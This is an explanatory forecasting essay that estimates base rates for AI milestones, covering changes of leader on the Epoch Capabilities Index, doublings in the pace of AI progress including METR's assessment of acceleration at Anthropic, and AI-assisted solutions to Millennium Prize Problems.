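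Even if one laboratory pulled far ahead of the others, its own next model would end the current model's lead. Of the 20 changes of leader on the ECI, nine were between models from the same company. If leads are counted by company instead, OpenAI has had leads of 200, 216 and 180 days since GPT-4's lead ended. Only ten company leads have finished in that time, and the same formula gives a 5% chance that the next one lasts at least 352 days. A question about a company is therefore about 15 times as likely to resolve "yes" as the same question about a model.

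For one model to hold a long lead, every company, including the leader, would have to go most of a year without releasing anything better. This could happen if progress slowed generally, or if companies kept their best models for selected customers and the index did not count them. Because such a change is possible, a forecast of about 1% for each new lead seems more reasonable than 0.34%.

Restrictions on release already make it harder to tell which model was the best at a given time. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that partner organizations were using it before any public release. The data for Epoch's July report lists an early version of Mythos Preview without a score. If it was better than GPT-5.5 Pro, the table has the wrong leader for part of the spring.

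Safety restrictions can also change a model's rank. Claude Fable 5 is a public version of Claude Mythos 5 with additional guardrails (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The older Claude Opus 4.8 answers some of the questions that Fable 5 refuses. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8's answers counted, but much lower when refusals counted as failures.

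Companies also have models that outsiders cannot test at all. Anthropic runs its own version of the ECI, mostly with internal benchmarks, and its scores are not comparable with the public ones. OpenAI also has its own version, which *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the contents of the company's safety report. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in June, and a competitor releases a better one in July. The public record shows a lead of one month. But the first model may have been the best in the world for six months, or the competitor may have had its better model since February.

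## Doublings in the pace of AI progress

Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year between December 2021 and April 2024, and by about 15 points a year from then until December 2025. A trend break like this matters more than most single jumps because it brings forward every later milestone. It is also harder to forecast than a change of leader, because the index has had 20 changes of leader since GPT-4 came out but only one clear change of slope.

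METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by *time horizon*, which is how long a person needs for the software tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about five minutes in March 2023. Claude Opus 4.5 had one of almost five hours in November 2025, though the uncertainty ranged from under two hours to about 20. Epoch AI looked for a break in this series too and found a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

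The true speed-up may have been larger. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that AI finds each doubling of human time equally hard. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours. The best horizon in METR's data reached 30 minutes in October 2024, the month of Epoch's break. Progress was therefore faster after the break even though longer horizons had become harder to reach.

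### How to fit a breakpoint

Epoch AI began with 149 models and kept the 17 that had beaten every earlier one. It then tried 5,000 possible break dates, leaving out the earliest and latest tenth of the period. For each date h, it fitted two straight lines that had to meet there:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − h)

The slope is b before the break and b + c after it. Epoch chose April 8, 2024 as the break because that date gave the smallest sum of squared errors. The slope was 8.3 points per year before the break and 15.5 after it, or 1.85 times as steep.

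A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch compared them with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that penalizes extra parameters. The AIC favored the bent line by 13.5 to 1. With only 17 data points, a standard correction for small samples reduces this to about 4 to 1. Epoch also refitted the lines to randomly resampled data. In the middle 90% of these fits, the second slope was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the first, and the break fell between March 2023 and August 2024.

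That whole range is earlier than the release of the first *reasoning models*, which is the most popular explanation for the break. OpenAI released these models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, to work through a problem before answering.

A later analysis by Epoch AI suggests why the dates don't match. Epoch fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, without requiring the lines to meet. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. The two lines cross in about February 2024 when extended backward, so a fit that doesn't allow a jump puts the bend too early. The 2024 speed-up was probably a jump followed by a steeper slope, and only the slope counts as a doubling of the pace.

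### Eight curves for the same data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves on four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

| Curve | Past breaks it implies |
|---|---|
| Straight line | None |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | One, when reasoning models appear |
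| Straight line with an optional bend | None or one, depending on the data |
| Line with a slowly growing slope (a logarithmic term) | None |
| Quadratic | None |
| Power law | None |
| Exponential | None |
| Hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a fixed date | None |

Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to results up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of the following six months. It then added one more result to the data and repeated the process until the results ran out. This penalizes curves that are flexible enough to fit any past data but predict badly.

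On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning and other models did best overall, and the reasoning line was two to three times as steep. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Epoch attributes this to WeirdML giving models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not been training them for. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

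The three measures that sped up are not independent evidence of faster progress, because they follow many of the same models and mostly cover programming and mathematics. In those fields, a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

For any one measure, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the best one, and such a curve has no breaks to count toward a base rate. Epoch's two slopes are averages over periods whose midpoints are about two years apart. If the slope grew exponentially between them, it doubled every two and a quarter years, and at that rate it would reach 31 points a year in the spring of 2027 without any sudden change. As with the Royal Navy's ships, whether the record contains an unusual event depends on which curve the forecaster considers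 normal.

### The chance of another doubling

Suppose the 2024 break is real and counts as one event in four years. The gamma–Poisson formula then gives a 20% chance of another break within a year if a = 0, and 28% if a = ½. Over three years, the chances are 43% and 57%.

These estimates look more precise than they are. An exact 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from one break every 158 years to 1.4 breaks a year, so the chance of another break within a year could be from 0.6% to 75%.

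The count of one may also be too high, because Epoch chose the break date after seeing the data. Someone who checks five unrelated dates, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, will find at least one break in a steady trend 23% of the time. Most of the 5,000 dates Epoch tried were close together, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. But the AIC counts the break date as only one extra parameter, which is probably too lenient after such a wide search. Testing the curves on unseen data helps less than it might, since Epoch already knew about the reasoning models when it decided to fit them with a separate line.

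People also tend to look for a break when a graph already seems to bend. In that case, a forecaster should leave out the 2024 break, just as the first earthquake is left out of the Chilean record. That leaves no events in four years, and the chance of a break in the next year falls to 11% with a = ½.

### Was the 2024 speed-up temporary?

Reasoning models may have improved quickly because their developers started with almost no computing for reinforcement learning. Epoch estimates in its data notes that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, used about a tenth as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Three months later, a slide that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 implied that the model used equal amounts for both. A company can make that tenfold increase without doubling its total computing. Another tenfold increase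 would require far more, so the gains might shrink and the index might return to its old pace.

The index kept rising at about the same pace in the following year. The best score rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This is evidence against a temporary gain, and also against the smooth exponential curve, which implied that the pace would rise by about 30% between the two periods. The test is rough, though, because Fable 5's score has a 90% interval more than six points wide. The second rate would be 11 points a year at the low end of that interval and 19 at the high end.

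The best score then did not change for almost three months. By mid-August it was two points below the trend, well within Epoch's 90% prediction range. GPT-6 Astra brought it back to the trend in September with 166 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, six points above the trend and at the top of the range.

If the pace had doubled in June, the best score in early November would have been almost exactly 174. But Epoch's change of method raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 166 to 169, and subtracting the same three points from Fable 5.2's score would leave it only three points above the trend. These scores show no sign of a return to the old pace, but more models are needed to show whether a second doubling has begun. Even a real doubling would take about six months to push the best score clearly outside Epoch's range.

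### A doubling inside one company

METR had access to data on Anthropic's unreleased models for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

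Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's calculation, which used Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, including unreleased models. Scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors had probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025.

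When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might understate how good its models were, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The speed-up would also look too large if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 had been unusually slow. Many of the company's benchmarks are close to saturated, and METR considers the link between these scores and broader real-world ability uncertain. Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure in public models.

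The most serious weakness is that outsiders can't check the conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR does not accept payment for its work, but it depends on companies for access.

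Epoch's public scores allow a partial check for a doubling. Anthropic's best score rose 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then 22.4 points a year to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 1.7 times as fast. If the second period ends at Claude Opus 4.8, released only 12 days before Fable 5, the ratio falls to 1.3, so much of the public evidence for a doubling comes from one model.

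In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered the same problem with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and more restricted model. On Anthropic's index, it represented about six months of progress in two. Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat. METR's finding about compute is evidence against the latter. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a one-time jump, because they continued the faster trend and raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9.

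Even if Anthropic's pace doubled, this may not count as a second event for the base rate. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that the 2024 break was in OpenAI's progress, which set the industry's pace because OpenAI was ahead for much of the following period. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company had sped up once, and the industry was not moving at four times its original pace. Anthropic's speed-up might be the gain from reasoning training, arriving a year later.

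METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist about how the fast progress began, since it thinks causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025. They disagree about why Anthropic's progress was still fast a year later, which is the question the redactions obscure most. If nostalgebraist is right, the industry's count of doublings stays at one and the next will need a new method, whereas if METR is right, the next will need only more of what is already happening.

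According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly causing the increase. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, concluded from the policy and METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. A forecasting question that used this definition could have been in dispute within days.

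### From METR's estimate to a date

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo and others run, used METR's assessment to forecast when AI will take over AI research. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. METR's figures give almost the same result, since 80% of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7, for a total of about 1.7.

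Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The model simulates many possible futures with different assumptions, such as how quickly AI gets better at choosing research directions. The group continued to use it, but kept only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In half of those, a "superhuman AI researcher", one that a company would prefer to the best human research team, arrived by February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates were later, because this implied slower growth between May and November than most of the remaining simulations had.

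Simpler methods gave later dates too. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment along a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much more they get done with AI gave mid-2028. After weighing all of this, every author thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Their estimates of the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

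This is an inside view, and it can respond to news much faster than a base rate can. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasting methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because nobody knew what time horizon an automated programmer would need, but the forecast dates hardly changed. The large change came in November, mainly because of METR's report.

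The forecast is therefore very sensitive to one uncertain measurement. If Anthropic's true speed-up were 1.3, which would not surprise METR, and AI caused 80% of it, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz. Filtering is also less reliable when so few simulations match, because those that remain have unusual settings, which may be wrong in other ways. Lifland and his coauthors investigated why their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion.

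### When AI does the research

The record from 2021 to 2025 shows how often human researchers, with modest help from AI, changed the pace of progress. It becomes less relevant to forecasts as AI does more of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

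Cotra estimates how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Better methods are only one source of progress, alongside more computing, so the methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and computing matter equally,

improvement in methods ∝ √(labor × computing)

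Doubling or tripling the pace of improvement takes four to nine times the labor if computing for experiments stays the same. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because easy ideas run out sooner when progress is faster. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. Todd is skeptical of such reports because METR once found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

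Suppose the next calendar year contains ten times as much research labor as each of the previous four. If labor is the right measure of exposure, the chance of another break within a year rises from 20% to 71% with a = 0. If a year at Anthropic's new pace counts as only two ordinary years, the chance is 33%. Davidson had the same problem with counting researcher-years, but now the number of effective researchers can change within months.

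The constant-rate assumption fails as well. A break in 2024 doesn't directly make another in 2026 more likely when people do the research, but when AI does it, one doubling could help bring about the next because each improvement also improves the researcher. The effect could be weaker because ideas get harder to find, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

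METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". People were still making the most important decisions, as they were in 2024. For now, the historical base rate of 20% to 28% a year therefore seems a reasonable starting point for the public index. The evidence from Anthropic is a reason to go higher, but how much higher depends mostly on evidence that Anthropic has not released.

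## Millennium Prize Problems solved by AI

AI's solutions to the Millennium Prize Problems are easy to count because a proof has a release date and a computer can check every step. By comparison, a change in the pace of progress is hard to date, and outsiders often can't check it. However, the record contains only three solutions, one of them by a human.

The Clay Mathematics Institute announced the seven problems in Paris on May 24, 2000, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The table roughly describes each problem and gives its status at the end of November 2026, as 陳 reported it.

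| Problem | Rough version of the question | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | Is every finite three-dimensional space without holes or edges a deformed sphere? | Yes (Perelman, 2002–2003) |
| Navier–Stokes | Does a smoothly moving fluid always keep moving smoothly, according to the standard equations? | No (OpenAI, September 2026) |
| Riemann hypothesis | Are the prime numbers spread out as evenly as Bernhard Riemann's 1859 guess implies? | Yes (Alpöge and Claude, November 2026) |
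| Yang–Mills and the mass gap | Does the theory of the force that binds quarks have an exact mathematical form, and do all its particles have mass? | First half proved |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Can a certain function reveal how many fractional solutions a cubic equation has? | Partial results |
| Hodge conjecture | Can certain features of complicated shapes be built from pieces that equations describe? | Partial results |
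| P versus NP | If a computer can check an answer quickly, can it also find one quickly? | Open |

We can turn the record before AI into a rate by counting *problem-years*, where one problem-year is one problem staying open for one year. The Poincaré conjecture was open for about three years after the list appeared, and the other six problems had each been open for more than 26 years by September 2026. That makes about 160 problem-years with one solution. With six problems open, this rate implies one solution every 27 years, which agrees with the earlier figure of about 4% a year. Counting in problem-years matters once solutions start to arrive, because four open problems provide fewer chances for a solution than six.

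A rate estimated from a single event is imprecise. An exact 95% interval runs from one solution per 29 problem-years to one per 6,300.

### How long conjectures stay open

Larger collections of conjectures give a more stable rate. In 2010, a New Scientist article used 18 solved problems to estimate a roughly 50% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. One reader objected that the sample left out unsolved problems. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) repeated the exercise with 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, 60 of them settled and 84 still open.

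Averaging the 60 waiting times would have been misleading. The number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, roughly in step with the world's population, so much of the list was recent. If a recent conjecture has been solved, it must have been solved quickly. Hisano and Sornette therefore simulated lists that grew at this rate and gave each conjecture a random waiting time. They looked for patterns of waiting times that reproduced both the real data and the real ratio of solved to open problems. A constant 1% chance of a solution each year, which means an average wait of 100 years, fitted about as well as three more complicated patterns.

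Hisano and Sornette gave P versus NP a 41% chance of being solved by 2024, which looks too high. The figure equals 1 − e^(−0.01 × 53), which applies a 1% annual chance to the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. But 41 of those years had already passed without a solution when they made the forecast, and a 1% annual chance over the remaining 12 gives only 11%. They mention allowing for growth in the number of mathematicians, but the annual chance would have had to average more than 4% to reach 41% in 12 years.

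*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020), a study for AI Impacts, treated the open problems differently. It used a Kaplan–Meier estimate, a method common in medical research, which calculates, for each age, the share of conjectures still open at that age that were then solved. An open conjecture therefore counts for as long as it has existed. The half-life was 117 years, equivalent to one solution per 169 problem-years, which is the source of Davidson's 1-in-170 figure.

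This is very close to the one in 160 for the Millennium problems, though the match may be luck. The data also has biases in both directions. Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, which makes conjectures look easier than they are. Unusually hard conjectures may also become more famous, which makes conjectures look harder. Hisano and Sornette suspected that their list was missing many conjectures that mathematicians had settled within a few decades.

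Their main conclusion was that mathematics had changed too much for waiting times to support confident forecasts. The change they had in mind was the growing number of mathematicians, but the warning applies even more to AI solvers.

### Forecasts from before September 2026

Forecasters expected faster progress than the old rate implied, but they expected the next solution much too late. In November 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for when the next Millennium problem would be solved was September 2031, with a 25% chance of a solution before October 2028. The old rate would have put the median around 2044. The 230 people who had answered isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) gave AI a 38% chance of being the solver. A much smaller group's median dates for individual problems were May 2052 for Yang–Mills, December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis and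 September 2072 for P versus NP.

Predicting "no change" was still correct for very short periods. In January 2025, 75 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* gave a 0.8% chance that this would happen before that July, and it didn't.

Longer forecasts about AI depended heavily on their resolution criteria. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. In June 2026, the median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. A year earlier, the median had been July 2036. It moved seven months closer over that year of rapid AI progress, though the question had only 17 forecasters, who may not have updated their forecasts often.

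Traders on Manifold were more optimistic. In May 2025, the market *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* stood at 39%. It requires a peer-reviewed paper, general acceptance among mathematicians and credit for the AI as the principal solver, but not recognition by the Clay institute. In April, another market, *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved*, stood at 47%. It counts a solution by anyone before 2030, but only if the institute recognizes the proof.

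Two Manifold markets, both titled *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, show how rough such figures can be. In July 2025, one gave a 31% chance that this would happen between 2025 and 2029. The other gave 55% for the same years, even though its strict rules required the AI to produce the final argument on its own, with no new mathematical insights from humans. The second market divided the years into fewer, wider ranges, which may explain part of the gap.

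Experts were cautious too. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI early in 2026 that the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as the easier questions in a mathematical olympiad. He said AI could not do any task that takes a human six months, but he would not be surprised by high-quality mathematical research once it could. In the successful attempt, OpenAI tried its new model on all six open problems. Its researcher Noam Brown said "We didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

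### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Engineers use them for aircraft and weather forecasts, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly could develop a *singularity*, meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Proving any one of four statements solves the official problem. Under statements A and B, flows without an external force always stay smooth, in unlimited space and in a space that repeats itself, respectively. Under statements C and D, a flow can break down in those two settings, and a smooth external force is allowed.

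Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already done much of the groundwork. They combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one flow with a singularity, a method that Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes as an "infinite cascade". Each flow needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was too irregular for the official problem. The remaining step was to make it smooth.

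OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents took that step. On September 1, the company heard a rumor that two Millennium problems had been solved. It gave groups of agents different versions of every open Millennium problem, along with some easier problems. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, a question similar to Navier–Stokes but about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, collected their best ideas and passed them on.

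A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on September 5, roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward, becoming longer and thinner as it speeds up. The terms in the equations grow without limit but nearly cancel, which leaves a smooth force. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check it. OpenAI published the result on September 8. It establishes C and D, disproving the claim that flows always stay smooth.

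Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports an estimate of at least $10 million for computing and electricity. OpenAI said it would not claim the $1 million prize.

Critics call the external force a loophole because it was designed to make the fluid break down. The official problem allows such a force, so the solution belongs in a count of solved Millennium problems, but a forecaster interested in how fluids behave on their own might exclude it. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a proof for fluids without any external force. 陳 notes that they had not released the main computer calculations by the end of November.

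It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to AI. OpenAI started its effort after a rumor about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had spent about a year on related problems with the help of several AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before it was public, but that it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models. In this case, "AI solving a problem" also includes years of human work that brought the problem within reach.

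### The Riemann hypothesis

In August 2026, Claude made progress on a related question about prime numbers, but Scientific American reported that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution. Alpöge released the proof on November 20, 33 years before the median forecast on Metaculus. According to Daily Baltic, he said he had worked with Claude for about six weeks and had proposed the initial strategy.

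The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The day after the release, the team that maintains Lean and its mathematics library confirmed that the proof was correct and that it proved the right statement. By the end of November, nobody had explained the ideas behind it.

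### Two solutions in 73 days

The second solution came 73 days, or a fifth of a year, after the first. Five problems were open during that time, for a total of one problem-year. At the old rate of one solution per 160 problem-years, the chance of a solution in that time was 1 − e^(−1/160), or about 0.6%.

This is strong evidence that the rate has changed, but the probability that the old rate still holds is not 0.6%, because it also depends on what other rate was plausible. If AI had raised the rate to one solution per three problem-years, the chance of a second solution within 73 days would have been 28%, about 45 times as high as under the old rate. Someone who gave this explanation a 10% chance after Navier–Stokes should have raised that to more than 80% after the Riemann proof.

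The calculation leaves out Navier–Stokes because the 73 days began with its solution. It also leaves out the chance that a second solution could have quickly followed Perelman's proof, though none did. Including that chance roughly doubles the probability of such a coincidence, to about 1.4%, which is still low.

The two solutions were also connected. Alpöge's work on fluids prompted OpenAI's attempt at Navier–Stokes, and both proofs relied on models that had not existed a year earlier. Those models are what changed, so the old rate is even less plausible. The connection also makes the two solutions weaker evidence of how often new ones will arrive, since two milestones from one advance may count as only one.

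### Counting from 2000 or from 2026

The chance of another solution within twelve months depends mainly on which years the forecaster counts. With four problems left and k solutions in T problem-years, it is

1 − e^(−4k/T)

Between May 2000 and December 5, 2026, three Millennium Prize Problems were solved in about 162 problem-years, where a problem-year is one problem remaining unsolved for one year. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the four remaining problems is solved within a year is 7%. Using only the period from January 1 to December 5, 2026, when two were solved in 5.3 problem-years, the chance is 78%. That is close to the 80% from giving each remaining problem a one-in-three chance of being solved within the year.

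The pooled estimate is too low because it gives 2003 the same weight as 2026, and the 73-day gap shows that those years were very different. The estimate from 2026 alone is too high because that year was singled out for containing two solutions.

Suppose that solutions arrive at random, once every two years on average, and the rate never changes. About 9% of years will then have two or more. A forecaster who waits for such a year and estimates the rate from that year alone will get at least two solutions a year, at least four times the true rate. The forecaster will then put the chance of at least one solution in the following year at 86% or higher, when the true chance is 39%.

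The next table shows the effect of the starting date.

| Count begins | Solutions | Problem-years | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 24, 2000, when the list appeared | 3 | 162 | 7% |
| March 14, 2023, when GPT-4 came out | 2 | 22 | 30% |
| September 12, 2024, when the first reasoning models came out | 2 | 13 | 46% |
| January 1, 2026 | 2 | 5.3 | 78% |
| September 8, 2026, without Navier–Stokes itself | 1 | 1.2 | 97% |

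Choosing the start date for a reason other than the solutions makes the estimate less inflated. The release of the first reasoning models is a good choice because it marks a change in the AI rather than in its results, and it gives an estimate of 46%. Even this choice benefits from hindsight, since reasoning models might have seemed less important if they had solved nothing. It also somewhat understates current AI's chances, because the models of late 2024 had no realistic chance of solving a Millennium problem.

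These figures assume each rate is known exactly. Allowing for uncertainty about the rate, using the gamma–Poisson formula with no imaginary events, lowers the 78% to 68% but barely changes the 7%.

### How much of the change was effort

If the new rate comes from a burst of spending, it may not last. OpenAI's agents did at most about a century of continuous work on Navier–Stokes, or about 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. The true figure is lower because the effort started with only about 100 agents.

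Suppose that 100 mathematicians had been working full-time on each open problem since 2000. The old rate would then be one solution per 16,000 working years, and another 440 working years would have had about a 3% chance of producing one. Unless far fewer people were working on these problems, the number of hours does not explain the result. Either the agents were much better at the task than an average mathematician, or Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had left a problem that was much easier than the others, and probably both.

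Token counts give a rough measure of how OpenAI divided its effort. Its agents produced about 300 billion tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and about 130 billion of these went into Navier–Stokes. The rest went to the other five Millennium problems and various other questions. The agents solved none of those five, so OpenAI's campaign had one success in six attempts. The five failures are weak evidence of how hard the problems were, since OpenAI moved agents away from them within days. Another company's model proved one of the five, the Riemann hypothesis, ten weeks later.

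Other campaigns may have failed without an announcement, so the success rate across all companies could be lower than one in six.

Famous problems still cost much more to solve than ordinary ones. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had been stuck for at least a decade, at a stated computing cost of about $2,000 in total, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Navier–Stokes cost at least ten thousand times as much as one of these. But serious attempts at all four remaining problems would cost $40 million even at $10 million each, so money is unlikely to prevent them. Repeating the same attempt with more agents may still achieve little, because copies of one model tend to fail for the same reasons.

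### The four problems that are left

The remaining problems may be harder for AI than the two it solved. Yang–Mills seems the closest to a solution. On October 26, OpenAI announced a Lean proof that the theory exists, and a committee of physicists chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross confirmed the proof in November. The other half of the problem, the mass gap, is still open. The existence proof gives mathematicians an exact object to study, but the mass gap could still be harder to prove.

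Palazzolo reported in September that OpenAI was close to another solution, and the story's keywords include the Hodge conjecture. By the end of November, according to 陳, OpenAI had only partial results on the Hodge and Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjectures, and nobody had independently verified them. Two months without a full solution is modest evidence against a quick one, although a nearly complete proof can still depend on one very difficult step.

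Combining known techniques is less likely to solve P versus NP than the other three problems, because complexity theorists have shown that several broad families of methods can't settle it, at least under common assumptions in cryptography. Forecasters on Metaculus gave it the latest date of the problems listed. Nobody has announced a partial result that leaves only a clear last step.

Leaving out P versus NP lowers the chance from 78% to 68% when counting from January 2026, and from 46% to 37% when counting from the first reasoning models. If the other three are also half as likely to be solved as the earlier problems were, the estimates become 43% and 20%. Halving is a guess, but it shows how much the estimates depend on the difficulty of the unsolved problems.

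Better models make another solution more likely. Both solutions came in the last four months of the period counted, and the models used for them will soon be out of date. There seems to be about a 50% chance that a computer will have checked a complete solution to one of the four remaining problems by December 5, 2027. A forecast below 20% would make sense only if most of the recent change were temporary, and one above 80% only if the remaining problems were no harder than the first two or AI improved fast enough to make up for it.

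### A wider class of famous problems

Three solutions are a small sample, so a forecaster may be tempted to add other famous results. AI settled two important questions in theoretical computer science during the same autumn. The first was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time a computer needs to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted it in October. The second was VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of it on November 23.

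Neither result solves P versus NP. Proving the Exponential Time Hypothesis would also have proved P ≠ NP, because the hypothesis is the stronger claim, but refuting it leaves P versus NP open. VP ≠ VNP points toward P ≠ NP, the answer most experts expect, but it concerns calculations that use only addition and multiplication, where mathematicians can use tools from algebra.

Adding these two to the Millennium solutions gives four famous results in 76 days. If the count starts from the first result and excludes it, there were three in the 88 days to December 5. The gamma–Poisson formula then gives more than a 99% chance of another within a year. This forecast is believable for "another famous theorem", but it is much less informative about the four problems that remain on the Clay institute's list.

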